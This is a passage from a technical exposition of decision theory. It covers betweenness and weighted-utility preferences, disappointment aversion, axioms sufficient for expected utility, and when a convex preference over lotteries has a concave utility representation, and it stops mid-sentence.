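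The local utilities let us reuse results about expected utility. Dekel shows that the agent respects first-order stochastic dominance exactly when every local utility increases with money, and dislikes mean-preserving spreads if every local utility is concave. Betweenness implies convexity, so by Dekel's 1989 result an agent with concave local utilities also likes diversification. Machina had earlier derived such global properties from local ones by differentiating the function that represents the preference. But Dekel constructs a betweenness preference over three outcomes that no differentiable function represents, and the local utilities can still be used there.

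### Weighted utility and the Allais paradox

Chew and MacCrimmon proposed a betweenness preference with an explicit formula in 1979. Each outcome has a utility u(x) and a positive weight w(x), and

V(p) = (the sum of w(x)u(x)p(x)) / (the sum of w(x)p(x)).

If all the weights are equal, this is expected utility. The table gives an example where they differ, with three outcomes x₁, x₂ and x₃, from worst to best, that have utilities 0, 0.82 and 1 and weights 1, 0.7 and 1. Any probability not listed goes to x₁.

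| Lottery | Sum of w(x)u(x)p(x) | Sum of w(x)p(x) | V |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₂ for sure | 0.574 | 0.7 | 0.82 |
| 80% chance of x₃ | 0.8 | 1 | 0.80 |
| 25% chance of x₂ | 0.1435 | 0.925 | 0.155 |
| 20% chance of x₃ | 0.2 | 1 | 0.20 |

The agent prefers x₂ for sure to an 80% chance of x₃, but prefers a 20% chance of x₃ to a 25% chance of x₂. Dividing both chances of winning by four reverses the preference, as it did for many people in Kahneman and Tversky's experiment. The low weight on x₂ makes no difference when x₂ is certain, because it cancels. But in the 25% lottery, x₂ has only 0.175/0.925, or about 19%, of the total weight. For this agent, even multiplying both chances by 0.94 is enough to reverse the preference.

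Betweenness still holds. The value of αp + (1−α)q is an average of V(p) and V(q), with weights proportional to α∑w(x)p(x) and (1−α)∑w(x)q(x). It therefore equals V(p) when V(p) = V(q), and otherwise lies strictly between them. For example, x₂ for sure and an 82% chance of x₃ are both worth 0.82, and so is their even mixture (0.697/0.85 = 0.82).

In the triangle, the segment joining x₂ for sure to the 80% chance of x₃ has a slope of 4, as does the segment joining the 25% chance of x₂ to the 20% chance of x₃. An expected utility maximiser's indifference lines all have the same slope. If that slope is above 4, the maximiser prefers x₂ in both choices; if it is below 4, x₃ in both; and if it is exactly 4, both choices are ties. The weighted-utility agent's indifference line has a slope of 4.56 through x₂ for sure but 1.64 through the 25% chance of x₂, so the agent prefers x₂ in the first choice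 and x₃ in the second.

HET Website's *Alternative Expected Utility* explains that the indifference lines of a weighted utility, when extended, all meet at a single point. In this example the point is below and to the left of the triangle, at −0.42 on the horizontal axis and −1.91 on the vertical axis, where both sums in the formula are zero. The lines fan out from it, with slopes rising from 1.35 at the worst corner to 6.94 at the best.

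Weighted utility also fits Dekel's formula. *On the (Non-)Uniqueness of Random Non-Expected Utility* (Lin, 2026) gives its local utility as w(x)u(x) + (1−w(x))v, provided the worst and best outcomes have utilities 0 and 1 and weights of 1. Here x₂ has a local utility of 0.574 + 0.3v. That is 0.82 when the agent evaluates lotteries as good as x₂, but only about 0.62 at the level of the 25% lottery, which gives that lottery a utility of about 0.25 × 0.62 = 0.155.

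### Disappointment aversion

The best-known betweenness preference comes from Gul (1991), in *A Theory of Disappointment Aversion*, and has just one more parameter than expected utility, β. An outcome is disappointing if its utility is below the value of the lottery that produced it, and elating if its utility is above. The value v of the lottery solves

v = (the sum of p(x)u(x) over elating outcomes + (1+β) × the sum of p(x)u(x) over disappointing outcomes) / (1 + β × the probability of disappointment).

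Disappointing outcomes thus count 1+β times as much as elating ones. The agent is disappointment averse if β is positive, elation seeking if β is between −1 and 0, and an expected utility maximizer if β = 0. Bellini, Maccheroni and colleagues (2025), in *Disappointment Aversion and Expectiles*, show that for the same v, the expected amount by which utility exceeds v equals 1+β times the expected amount by which it falls short.

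With β = 1 and utility equal to money, the four options from Kahneman and Tversky have these values. The sure $3,000 is worth 3,000, and the 80% chance of $4,000 is worth 3,200/1.2 = 2,667. The 25% chance of $3,000 is worth 750/1.75 = 429, and the 20% chance of $4,000 is worth 800/1.8 = 444. The agent therefore makes the typical Allais choices even though utility is linear in money.

For lotteries over $0, $3,000 and $4,000, the slope of this agent's indifference lines rises from 3 at the worst corner of the triangle to 6 at the line through the sure $3,000, then falls back to 3 at the best corner. The lines fan out below that line, where $3,000 is elating, and fan in above it, where $3,000 is disappointing.

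The steepest line passes through the sure outcome, as Negative Certainty Independence requires, and Dillenberger showed that Gul's agents satisfy that axiom whenever β is positive. The weighted-utility agent violates it because the lines keep getting steeper beyond x₂. That agent is indifferent between x₂ for sure and an 82% chance of x₃, but after each is mixed evenly with x₃, the mixture with x₂ is worth 0.926 and the other is worth 0.91.

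### The explicit formula

Gul's equation is awkward to use, because one has to know a lottery's value to tell which outcomes are disappointing. Since a disappointment-averse agent satisfies Negative Certainty Independence, some set of utility functions must represent the preference as cautious expected utility. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues showed in 2020 that the local utilities are such a set. For each reference level z, define

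k_z(x) = u(x) if u(x) is at most z, and (u(x) + βz)/(1+β) if u(x) is above z.

When β is positive, the agent values a lottery at its lowest certainty equivalent over all the functions k_z, and when β is negative, at its highest. Either value can be calculated without first solving an equation.

For the 80% chance of $4,000, again with β = 1 and utility equal to money, the certainty equivalents are as follows.

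| Reference level z | 0 | 2,000 | 2,667 | 3,000 | 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty equivalent under k_z | 3,200 | 2,800 | 2,667 | 2,800 | 3,200 |

The lowest certainty equivalent is 2,667, the value that Gul's equation gives, and it occurs where the reference level z equals the lottery's own value. Each k_z has a kink at z, and the kink reduces the certainty equivalent most when it falls at the lottery's own value, which separates the disappointing outcomes from the elating ones.

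The proof applies to any betweenness preference over money that satisfies Negative Certainty Independence. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues show that the linear core of a betweenness preference ranks p at least as high as q exactly when p's expected utility is at least as high as q's under every local utility. By their earlier theorem on cautious expected utility, p's true certainty equivalent is the smallest of its certainty equivalents under any set of functions that describes the core in this way. The local utility at V(p) attains this minimum, because p and its true certainty equivalent lie in the same flat indifference set and so have the same expected utility under that function.

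The explicit formula also makes choices easier to predict. The lottery a disappointment-averse agent chooses from a closed convex set is also optimal for some expected utility maximiser whose utility function is at least as concave as u. If u is concave, the disappointment-averse agent therefore invests no more in a risky asset than an expected utility maximiser with the same u.

Bellini and colleagues give a different worst case, over probabilities instead of utilities. The agent imagines that an opponent may choose any one event and multiply its odds by 1+β. The opponent does the most damage by choosing the event of a disappointing outcome. For the 80% chance of $4,000, doubling the odds of getting nothing raises the probability of that outcome from 1/5 to 1/3, and the expected payoff is again $2,667. The two formulas describe the same choices, so we cannot tell from choices alone whether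 the agent doubts the utilities, doubts the probabilities, or dislikes disappointment.

Earlier, agents who judged acts by the worst case over a set of probabilities liked mixtures. Gul's agent also considers a worst case but is neutral about mixing tied lotteries, because the opponent may shift the odds of any event, including the coin flip that does the mixing. Some agents care only about the probabilities of outcomes and value an act at its lowest expected utility over a set of probability assignments. Bellini and colleagues prove that, among these agents, only those with Gul's preferences satisfy betweenness.

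They also propose a simple test for β. The experimenter finds two outcomes and a third whose utility is halfway between theirs, then asks what chance of the better outcome would make a gamble between the first two as good as getting the third for certain. The answer should be (1+β)/(2+β) whichever outcomes the experimenter picks. An expected utility maximiser needs a chance of 1/2, and an agent with β = 1 needs 2/3.

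Lin shows that the frequencies with which people choose each lottery from each menu identify the distribution of preferences among them if everyone maximises expected utility or everyone has Gul's disappointment aversion preferences. For betweenness preferences in general, different distributions can produce the same frequencies. For weighted utility, the frequencies identify the distribution when there are three prizes but may not when there are four or more.

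### Betweenness beyond lotteries

Payró (*Mixture-betweenness*, *Journal of Economic Theory*, 2025) extends Dekel's theorem from lotteries to any compact convex set of alternatives, and applies the result to acts with unknown probabilities and to menus.

For acts, Payró adds two assumptions: the agent obeys independence when the probabilities are known, and tastes don't depend on the state. The value v of an act then solves

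v = the sum, over all states, of μ(state, v) × the utility of the act's result in that state,

where μ(·, v) is a probability assignment that can change with v. Dekel's agent has a different utility function at each level, whereas Payró's has different beliefs.

Payró's example is an investor who can put t dollars into a company that will pay 3t if its technology succeeds and nothing if it fails. The investor keeps the money when t is small but, for fear of missing out, invests when t is large. For illustration, let utility be dollars divided by 100, and let the believed chance of success be 0.2 + 0.5v, where v is the value of investing. With $10 at stake, keeping the money is worth 0.10 and investing is worth 0.07. With $30, keeping it is worth 0.30 and investing is worth 0.33. With this utility function and a fixed belief, the amount at stake could not change the choice.

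This model excludes the preference for hedging that defines ambiguity aversion. Suppose the agent is indifferent between betting on red and betting on black from the urn with unknown proportions. By betweenness, an even mixture of the two bets is as good as either one. The mixture wins with a known probability of ½ whichever colour comes up, so each bet must be as good as a bet on a fair coin.

In Payró's other application, the agent first chooses a menu of lotteries and later picks a lottery from it, perhaps under temptation. An earlier model by Gul and Pesendorfer assumed independence over menus, so someone who doesn't mind having a tempting lottery q alongside p still won't mind after both are mixed with a third lottery. Payró lets temptation depend on the value of the whole menu, so an investor can not mind having a riskier option when the stakes are small but pay to avoid it when they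 are large.

*Violations of the betweenness axiom and nonlinearity in probability* (1994) reports widespread violations of betweenness in experiments with lotteries, but Payró argues that such evidence does not carry over to menus.

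## What must be added to reach full expected utility?

Betweenness makes an agent's indifference curves straight lines, and independence also makes them parallel. In *Expected utility, independence, and continuity*, Ozbek (2023) splits independence into weaker axioms and shows which of them, combined with which continuity conditions, are enough for expected utility. A convex preference can satisfy several of these weaker axioms without having an expected utility representation.

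### Splitting independence

Independence concerns mixing p and q with a common lottery. Varying only the common lottery, or only its weight, gives a weaker axiom.

Translation independence requires that replacing the common lottery in two mixtures, without changing its weight, never changes their ranking. If αp + (1−α)r is at least as good as αq + (1−α)r, then αp + (1−α)s is at least as good as αq + (1−α)s, for any lottery s. Scale independence requires that mixing p and q in the same proportion with the worst outcome, w, never changes their ranking.

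Each axiom rules out one version of Allais's paradox. Kahneman and Tversky's subjects violated scale independence, because their choice reversed after both options were mixed with $0. Allais's original example violates translation independence. Many people prefer $1 million for sure to a lottery with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing, but they prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. In each choice, the two options differ only in what happens with 11% of the probability. The other 89% pays $1 million under both options in the first choice and nothing under both in the second.

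Ozbek shows that independence is equivalent to translation independence plus scale independence, and also to translation independence plus betweenness. The proof for the first pair takes two steps. For any p, q and r, and any weight α strictly between 0 and 1, these statements are equivalent:

1. p is at least as good as q.
2. αp + (1−α)w is at least as good as αq + (1−α)w.
3. αp + (1−α)r is at least as good as αq + (1−α)r.

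Scale independence makes 1 and 2 equivalent, and translation independence makes 2 and 3 equivalent by exchanging w for r. Together they make 1 and 3 equivalent, which is the independence axiom. Conversely, independence implies both of these weaker axioms.

If we assume betweenness instead of scale independence, we can use q itself as the first common lottery. If p is better than q, then by betweenness αp + (1−α)q is better than q, and q is the same lottery as αq + (1−α)q. Translation independence then lets us replace the q that both mixtures share with any lottery r. The same argument works when p and q are equally good.

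### What each part does to the indifference curves

Under translation independence, the ranking of two lotteries depends only on the difference between their probabilities. If an arrow in the probability triangle points from one lottery to a better one, we can slide it anywhere else in the triangle without turning it, and it will still point from a worse lottery to a better one.

Translation independence makes indifference curves parallel, and nearly makes them straight. Suppose p and q tie, and let m be their midpoint. The arrow from p to m is the same as the arrow from m to q, so if m were better than p, q would be better than m and therefore better than p, which contradicts the tie. If m were worse than p, q would be worse than p for the same reason. So m ties with both. Repeating the argument gives ties at the quarter points, the eighths and so on, but it does not reach points that divide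 the segment in an irrational ratio. Translation independence alone allows an indifference line to have gaps at such points.

Scale independence makes every indifference curve an enlarged or reduced copy of the others, scaled from the corner where w is certain. Any ray from that corner therefore meets all the curves at the same angle, though the curves can bend. Betweenness makes the curves straight, without gaps, but lets their slopes differ.

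Betweenness and scale independence together should give expected utility, because straight lines that are scaled copies of one another must be parallel. Burghart, Epper and Fehr (2014), in *The Two Faces of Independence*, proved this for continuous preferences under which shifting probability to better outcomes is always an improvement. They call scale independence homotheticity, after the property in consumer theory that makes indifference curves expand in proportion from the origin.

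Their result also provides an indirect test of betweenness, because anyone who satisfies scale independence but violates independence must violate betweenness. Burghart and colleagues analysed the choices of 110 people in a laboratory experiment. About a third satisfied scale independence but violated independence, and another third satisfied independence. The running example's agent would belong to the first group, as would a rank-dependent agent whose w is a power function, such as √G or G².

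### Why continuity matters

Full independence does not give expected utility without continuity. Suppose an agent ranks lotteries by their expected utility under u from the running example, and uses v only to break ties. This preference satisfies independence, because mixing two lotteries with a common third preserves how they compare under both u and v. The agent prefers an 80% chance of c to a, since the two tie under u and the chance of c has the higher expected value under v. But the agent prefers a to any chance of c below 80%, even 79.9%. So no chance of c is exactly as good as a, and no assignment of numbers to lotteries can represent the whole ranking.

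Scale independence and betweenness are even more fragile. Ozbek's counterexample has three outcomes, w, m and c, from worst to best. The agent prefers the lottery with the higher chance of c given that the outcome is not w, breaking ties in favor of the lower chance of w.

Mixing with w doesn't change the proportion of c to m, so scale independence holds. The proportion in a mixture lies between the proportions in its components, which gives betweenness. But translation independence fails. Suppose p gives c and m a 40% chance each, q gives them a 20% chance each, and both give w otherwise. Both have the same proportion of c to m, so the agent prefers p, which has less chance of w. Mixing each evenly with w preserves this preference. If we mix each evenly with c instead, p becomes 70% c and 20% m, and q becomes 60% c and 10% m. Given that the outcome is not w, the chance of c is 78% for p's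 mixture and 86% for q's, so the agent prefers q's.

This agent would also prefer a one-in-a-million chance of c, with w otherwise, to m for sure. No increase in the chance of m can make up for the loss of that chance of c. Ozbek's weak continuity axiom rules out such preferences. For any two outcomes better than w, it requires the agent to be indifferent between at least one pair of lotteries over those outcomes and w, where one lottery gives a higher chance of the first outcome and the other gives a higher chance of the second.

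Assuming strictly ranked outcomes, a preference satisfies scale independence, betweenness and weak continuity if and only if it is an expected utility preference. With three outcomes, the proof goes like this:

1. Weak continuity supplies a tied pair of lotteries. Scale independence lets us move the segment between them towards or away from the corner for w, without changing its slope, until the line through it passes through m for sure.
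2. By betweenness, every lottery on that line ties with m. The line meets the edge between w and c at some lottery that gives c with probability k and w otherwise.
3. Every other lottery lies on a ray from w that crosses the line, or would cross it if extended. Scale independence therefore makes every parallel line an indifference line, and betweenness makes lines further from w better.

The agent ranks lotteries by expected utility, with utilities 0, k and 1.

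Ozbek argues that the theorem needs each of its axioms in full. One of the supporting examples fails, though this does not affect the theorem. The example is meant to show that preserving strict preferences under mixing with w would be too weak a condition, and it relies on the claim that Dekel's betweenness preferences satisfy that condition. But the weighted-utility agent, whose preference belongs to Dekel's class, violates the condition by making the Allais choices.

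### Even mixtures are enough

Ozbek shows that, under a stronger continuity axiom, translation independence at weight ½ is enough for expected utility. The axiom says that, for any lotteries p, q, r and s, the set of weights α at which αp + (1−α)r is at least as good as αq + (1−α)s contains its boundary points. Both lotteries being compared change with α, whereas ordinary continuity keeps one fixed. Under the same axiom, scale independence and betweenness, both at weight ½, are together also enough.

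Ordinary continuity is enough for the result about translation independence, because of a theorem that Israel Herstein and John Milnor published in 1953. Qin and Shubik (2015) state its three axioms in *A note on uncertainty and perception concerning measurable utility*: the preference is complete and transitive, it satisfies ordinary continuity, and if p and q tie, then ½p + ½r ties with ½q + ½r for every r. Together, these axioms are equivalent to expected utility.

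Translation independence at weight ½ implies Herstein and Milnor's condition. If p and q tie, the argument about arrows shows that ½p + ½q ties with q, which is ½q + ½q. Replacing the ½q common to both mixtures with ½r shows that ½p + ½r ties with ½q + ½r, as the condition requires. McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2021) show in *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom* that the two forms of continuity are equivalent once independence holds.

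Denti (2015), in *Expected Utility*, remarks that the theorem is much harder to prove from this axiom than from full independence. Call a lottery a yardstick if it gives the best outcome c with some probability and w otherwise. The proof is short if we assume that the agent always prefers a yardstick with a higher chance of c, and is indifferent between each lottery p and some yardstick. Let V(p) be the probability of c in that yardstick.

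Take any p and q. By Herstein and Milnor's axiom, replacing p in ½p + ½q with its yardstick leaves the agent indifferent, and so does replacing q with its yardstick. The result is a yardstick in which the probability of c is the average of V(p) and V(q). Therefore

V(½p + ½q) = ½V(p) + ½V(q).

Suppose V(αp + (1−α)q) differs from αV(p) + (1−α)V(q) by d at some weight α. The discrepancy is zero at weights 0 and 1. If α is at most ½, it is halfway between 0 and 2α, so the discrepancy at 2α must be 2d. If α is above ½, it is halfway between 1 and 2α−1, so the discrepancy at 2α−1 must be 2d. Repeating this step gives discrepancies of 4d, 8d and so on. But V always lies between 0 and 1, so d must be zero. V is therefore linear in probabilities, which makes it an expected utility function.

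*Expected Utility* (Ozbek, 2024) proves a theorem along these lines for agents who respect first-order stochastic dominance. The theorem needs more than a tie between every single outcome and a yardstick. The paper describes an agent who ranks lotteries by expected utility but breaks some ties according to the difference in the probability of one intermediate outcome. If the difference is rational, the lotteries tie. If it is irrational, an artificial rule that divides the irrational numbers into two halves decides which lottery is better. Each outcome ties with a yardstick, and mixing in equal proportions preserves every tie, but mixing at an irrational weight can break one. This agent also satisfies translation independence, and its indifference lines have the gaps described earlier.

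McCarthy and colleagues give a simpler case with only two outcomes, c and w. The agent prefers c for sure to every other lottery and is indifferent among the rest. Mixing never breaks a tie, because mixing in a lottery that doesn't guarantee c never produces one that does. Yet the agent is indifferent between a 99.99% chance of c and w for sure, which expected utility doesn't allow if c is better than w. Continuity fails because this indifference holds for every chance of c below 100% and breaks at 100%.

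Mononen, in *Expected Utility Without Linearity*, instead assumes that the agent cancels outcomes that two lotteries have in common before comparing them, provided the lotteries have the same probability tree. Such an agent maximises expected utility if they also either respect first-order stochastic dominance or have continuous preferences. Kahneman and Tversky's original prospect theory satisfies cancellation but not dominance, while their later cumulative version satisfies dominance but not cancellation.

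### Where the running example fails

A convex preference that is also mixture averse, continuous and monotonic satisfies betweenness, so adding scale independence gives expected utility.

The agent in the running example already satisfies scale independence. Both utility functions give w the value 0, so mixing a lottery with w at weight 1−α multiplies its score by α. The agent also satisfies independence for mixtures with c, the condition in Maccheroni's theorem. The preference is continuous and convex as well, but it violates translation independence:

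| Common lottery, with weight ½ | Score of the mixture with a | Score of the mixture with b |
|---|---|---|
| w | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| a | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| b | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| c | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The agent is indifferent between a and b when either is mixed with w, and likewise with c. But it would rather mix a with b than with a itself, and it would rather mix b with a than with b itself. Mixtures with w, like those with c, cannot reveal this failure of independence, because the agent has no doubts about w that could offset its doubts about a or b.

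### Three outcomes

This failure requires at least two intermediate outcomes. With only one, any preference that satisfies independence for mixtures with the best outcome and for mixtures with the worst outcome has an expected utility representation, whether or not it is convex.

Let the outcomes be w, m and c. Suppose the preference is complete, transitive and continuous, every lottery is at least as good as w and at most as good as c, and c is strictly better than w. Suppose also that mixing two lotteries with w, or with c, never changes their ranking.

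As in the proof of Maccheroni's theorem, every lottery p ties with exactly one yardstick, and V(p) is that yardstick's probability of c. That proof used convexity to show that a higher chance of c is better, but here the two mixing conditions are enough. Since c is better than w, mixing both with c shows that c for sure is better than every other yardstick. Mixing both sides of that comparison with w then shows that, of any two yardsticks, the one with the higher chance of c is better.

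As before, V(αp + (1−α)c) = αV(p) + 1−α. Mixing with w instead gives V(αp + (1−α)w) = αV(p).

Let k = V(m). Any lottery that gives m a positive probability can be built from m in two steps. First mix m with c in the proportions that the lottery gives them, which has the value

(p(m)k + p(c)) / (p(m) + p(c)).

Then mix the result with w, giving w the weight p(w). This multiplies the value by p(m) + p(c), so

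V(p) = p(m)k + p(c).

This is expected utility with utilities 0, k and 1. The formula also holds for yardsticks, the lotteries that give no chance of m. The derivation does not use convexity.

Neither condition is enough alone, even for a convex preference. The rank-dependent agent with w(G) = √G and u(x) = x assigns a value of 4 to both a sure 4 and a 16/81 chance of 9. Mixing each evenly with 0 preserves the tie, at 2.83. Mixing each evenly with 9, the best outcome, breaks it, since the mixture with the sure 4 is worth 7.54 and the mixture with the gamble is worth 6.96.

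For the opposite case, suppose an agent scores lotteries over w, m and c by the lower of two expected utilities. One scale gives w, m and c utilities of 0, 0.5 and 1, and the other gives them 0.2, 0.3 and 1. Both scales give c the same utility, so mixing with c preserves rankings. The agent is indifferent between m and a 30% chance of c (with w otherwise), since both score 0.3. Mixing each evenly with w breaks the indifference, because the mixture with m scores 0.25 and the other scores 0.15.

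### Four outcomes or more

With a second intermediate outcome, the same construction still works for most of the lottery. Given outcomes w, a, b and c, one can start from a mixture of a and b and then add c and w. But the two conditions say nothing about how the agent values the mixture of a and b. Let f(t) be the value of the lottery that gives a with probability t and b otherwise. Then

V(p) = (p(a) + p(b)) f(t) + p(c), where t = p(a) / (p(a) + p(b)).

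Any continuous function f with values between 0 and 1 gives a preference that satisfies both conditions. Expected utility requires f to be a straight line. In the running example, f(t) is the lower of 0.2 + 0.6t and 0.8 − 0.6t, which peaks in the middle. In the mixture-averse version, f dips in the middle. If f changes direction more than once, the preference is neither convex nor mixture averse.

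The argument that proved Maccheroni's V concave also applies to this V, so the preference is convex exactly when f is concave. A concave function that touches the straight line between its endpoints anywhere in the interior must coincide with that line. For a convex preference that satisfies both conditions, a single comparison therefore settles whether the agent maximises expected utility. The agent does so exactly when a coin flip between a and b ties with a coin flip between the yardstick that ties with a and the yardstick that ties with b. The running example fails this test, because the coin flip between a and b is worth 0.5 and the one between the yardsticks is worth 0.2.

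The same test works for more than four outcomes, using the even mixture of all the intermediate ones. Without convexity, one comparison is not enough, because f could cross the straight line at that point and differ from it elsewhere.

### Which axioms give expected utility

The preference is complete and transitive in every row, and "continuous" refers to ordinary continuity.

| Axioms | Expected utility? | Proof or counterexample |
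|---|---|---|
| Independence | No | Rank by E_u, then break ties by E_v |
| Independence, continuous | Yes | von Neumann and Morgenstern |
| Even mixing preserves ties, continuous | Yes | Herstein and Milnor |
| Translation independence at weight ½, continuous | Yes | Implies Herstein and Milnor's axiom |
| Scale independence, betweenness | No | Ozbek's agent who first compares c with m |
| Scale independence, betweenness, weak continuity | Yes | Ozbek |
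| Betweenness, continuous | No | Weighted utility |
| Convex, continuous, scale independence | No | Rank-dependent utility with w(G) = √G |
| Continuous, independence for mixtures with best and worst, three outcomes | Yes | Build every lottery from m |
| Convex, continuous, independence for mixtures with best and worst, four or more outcomes | No | Running example |
| The same axioms, plus one neutral mixture of all the intermediate outcomes | Yes | A concave f that touches its straight line |

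## Does a convex preference always have a concave utility function?

Some convex preferences have no concave utility function. Applying an increasing function g to a utility function V preserves quasi-concavity but can create or destroy concavity, so a preference represented by V has a concave utility function if some such g makes g(V) concave. The product rule, E_u p × E_v p, is not concave, since its value at an even chance of c and w is 0.25, while the average of its values at c and w is 0.5. But its square root ranks lotteries in the same way and is concave.

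A convex preference with a plateau below its best lotteries has no concave utility function. Suppose an agent compares lotteries over two outcomes, is indifferent among all those that give the better outcome a chance of at most ½, and prefers higher chances above ½. Let V(π) be the utility of a chance π of the better outcome. If V were concave, V(½) would be at least the average of V(0) and V(1). But V(½) equals V(0), which is less than V(1), so V(½) is below that average.

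### Ties on either side of a peak

Preferences without plateaus can fail too. *Concave utility question*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, contains an example with two outcomes. If π is the probability of one of them, the agent's value for the lottery is

u(π) = ½ − (π − ⅓)³(π − ⅔).

This function rises until π = 7/12 and then falls, so the preference is convex, and mixing a lottery with a strictly better one always improves it. The lotteries at ⅓ and ⅔ are equally good. The slope of u is 0 at ⅓ and −1/27 at ⅔, and a smooth rescaling g multiplies both slopes by the same number, g′(½). A concave function that is still rising after ⅓ must have a positive slope at ⅓, so g′(½) would have to be infinite. The slope at ⅔ would then be infinite, which is impossible for a concave function except at the endpoints of its domain.

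The ranking itself rules out a concave utility function. Raising π from ⅔ by 0.001 is as bad for this agent as lowering it from ⅓ by 0.046, and raising it by a millionth is as bad as lowering it by 0.0048. The ratio of the decrease to the increase is 46 in the first case and about 4,800 in the second, and it grows without limit as the steps shrink. If a concave function represented the ranking, this ratio would stay bounded, because the function's slopes at both points would be finite and nonzero.

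Connell and Rasmusen's *Concavifying the Quasiconcave* gives an exact test for single-peaked preferences on a line. A matching function pairs each lottery on one side of the peak with the equally preferred lottery on the other side. The preference has a strictly concave utility function if and only if the matching function and its inverse have bounded slopes, and the logarithm of the matching function's slope has bounded variation, meaning that its ups and downs add up to a finite total. These bounds need to hold only on intervals that stay away from the peak and the ends.

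The condition on the logarithm is necessary for a concave representation F to exist. The slope of the matching function at any point is the ratio of F's slopes at the two tied lotteries, and each of F's slopes changes in only one direction as we move away from the peak. The logarithm of the ratio is therefore the difference of two monotonic functions, which always has bounded variation. Connell and Rasmusen describe a smooth-looking preference that fails only this condition, because the logarithm of the slope oscillates faster and faster near one point.

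### The conditions of de Finetti, Fenchel and Kannai

Bruno de Finetti raised the general question in 1949, in a paper on "convex stratifications", or nested families of convex sets. De Pascale and Pegon (2025) explain in *A Rockafellar theorem for cyclically quasi-monotone maps* that any nested family of closed convex sets can be the level sets of a quasi-convex function, but there may be no convex function with those level sets. Taking the negative of the function turns this into the problem of finding a concave utility for a convex preference.

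De Finetti, in *Sulle stratificazioni convesse*, also gave a rescaling that often works. Replace a smooth representation f with −exp(−λf). Along any straight line, the second derivative of the new function is

λ exp(−λf) × (f″ − λ(f′)²),

which is negative if λ is larger than f″/(f′)². So the rescaling succeeds if that ratio has an upper bound over all lotteries and all directions. De Finetti noted that the mere existence of second derivatives is not enough.

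In 1953, Werner Fenchel found necessary and sufficient conditions for a convex preference to have a concave utility function. Monteiro remarks in *A class of convex preferences without concave representation* that all but one are easy to check. Yakar Kannai studied that condition further in 1977 and derived a formula for a concave representation whenever one exists. Hosoya (2021) writes in *An Axiom for Concavifiable Preferences in View of Alt's Theory* that Kannai's conditions are too complicated to interpret economically and hard even to check for a given preference.

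The version with second derivatives does have a readable geometric meaning. Connell and Rasmusen state it for any number of dimensions, and with three outcomes it runs as follows. Picture a smooth f as a height above the probability triangle. At each lottery, let s be the steepness of the surface, k the curvature of the indifference curve, s₁ the rate at which the steepness changes uphill, and s₂ the rate at which it changes along the curve. If k and s are positive, a rescaling g makes the surface strictly curved downwards in every direction exactly when

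g″(t)/g′(t) < −(s₁ + s₂²/(ks)) / s²

at every lottery with f = t. De Finetti's rescaling makes the left side equal to −λ everywhere. A general g can vary it from one indifference curve to the next, but has to use a single number for the whole of each curve. The right side must therefore have a lower bound along each curve, and the bounds must not add up to minus infinity over a short range of levels.

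The term s₂²/(ks) can prevent a concave utility function from existing. When an indifference curve is almost straight, k is close to zero, so the term is very large unless the steepness hardly changes along the curve. Betweenness makes all the curves exactly straight.

### What a concave representation provides

As in the proof of Maccheroni's theorem, a continuous concave V is the lower envelope of the planes above it. Each plane is an expected utility plus a constant, so V has the form

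V(p) = inf over v of (E_v p + c(v)).

Probabilities add up to one, so adding c(v) to the utility of every outcome is the same as adding it to the expected utility. V is therefore an infimum of expected utilities. Corrao, Fudenberg and Levine (2023), in *On Concave Functions over Lotteries*, prove the equivalence for any compact set of outcomes. They need only upper semicontinuity, meaning that the value of a limit of lotteries is never below the limit of their values.

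Cerreia-Vioglio's formula for all convex preferences allows any increasing distortion of each expected utility, subject to its regularity conditions. Concavity reduces the distortion to adding a constant. The product rule moves from one form to the other when we take its square root:

√(E_u p × E_v p) = min over λ of (λE_u p + (1−λ)E_v p) / (2√(λ(1−λ))),

where λ lies strictly between 0 and 1 and both expected utilities are positive. On the original scale, each expected utility had to be squared. On the new one, the value is the lowest of several expected utilities, with no distortion. These utility functions give different values to the best outcome c, which is how this preference can be concave and still violate Maccheroni's condition on mixtures with c.

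The infimum is not always a minimum, even with two outcomes. Corrao and colleagues use the entropy function,

V(π) = −π ln π − (1−π) ln(1−π).

For any t strictly between 0 and 1, suppose the two outcomes have utilities −ln t and −ln(1−t). The expected utility is never below V and equals it at π = t. At π = 0, V is 0, while the expected utility is −ln(1−t), which approaches 0 as t does but is always positive. Because the entropy curve is infinitely steep at its ends, no expected utility can equal V there and stay at or above it everywhere else.

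Corrao and colleagues also found that this problem affects Maccheroni's theorem, which was stated with a minimum. In their "snowcone" example, c is at the corner of the triangle where two edges meet at a right angle, and one indifference curve follows the far side of a circle that touches both edges. The other curves are copies of it scaled about c. The preference is continuous and convex, and mixing with c never changes a ranking. Where the curve reaches an edge, it is tangent to that edge, so the only straight line through that point with all the better lotteries on one side is the edge itself. An expected utility that attained the minimum there would have to be constant along the edge, but the agent prefers lotteries nearer c. The minimum is therefore not attained, though the representation still holds with an infimum.

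### Weighted utility has no concave rescaling

Weighted utility is a ratio y/z, where y is the sum of w(x)u(x)p(x) and z is the sum of w(x)p(x). In the earlier example, with weights 1, 0.7 and 1 and utilities 0, 0.82 and 1, y = 0.574p₂ + p₃ and z = 1 − 0.3p₂. Together, y and z determine the lottery, so we can use them as coordinates for the triangle. This change of coordinates is affine, so it does not affect whether a function is concave.

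Let g be any smooth increasing function, and write r for y/z. The second derivatives of g(r) are:

- with respect to y twice: g″/z²
- with respect to z twice: g″y²/z⁴ + 2g′y/z³
- with respect to y and z: −g″y/z³ − g′/z²

The determinant is the product of the first two minus the square of the third. All the terms that contain g″ cancel, which leaves

−g′(r)²/z⁴.

The Hessian determinant of a smooth concave or convex function of two variables is never negative. Here it is negative wherever g′ is positive, whichever g we choose, so the surface is saddle-shaped there and no smooth rescaling is concave or convex.

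An argument about slopes also covers rescalings with kinks, which the calculation does not. Suppose F is a concave representation of the same preference. At any lottery p inside the triangle, some plane touches the graph of F from above. That plane is the graph of expected utility for some function v, so E_v q ≥ F(q) for every lottery q, with equality at p.

F is constant along the indifference line through p. E_v is linear, never falls below F, and equals F at p, so on this line it has its minimum at p. A linear function with its minimum inside a segment is constant on that segment. The same plane therefore touches the graph of F along the whole line, and one number describes its slope in a given direction. For the plane that touches the graph along the line of lotteries with weighted utility t, let s(t) be v(x₃) − v(x₁), the gain per unit of probability moved from the worst outcome to the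 best.

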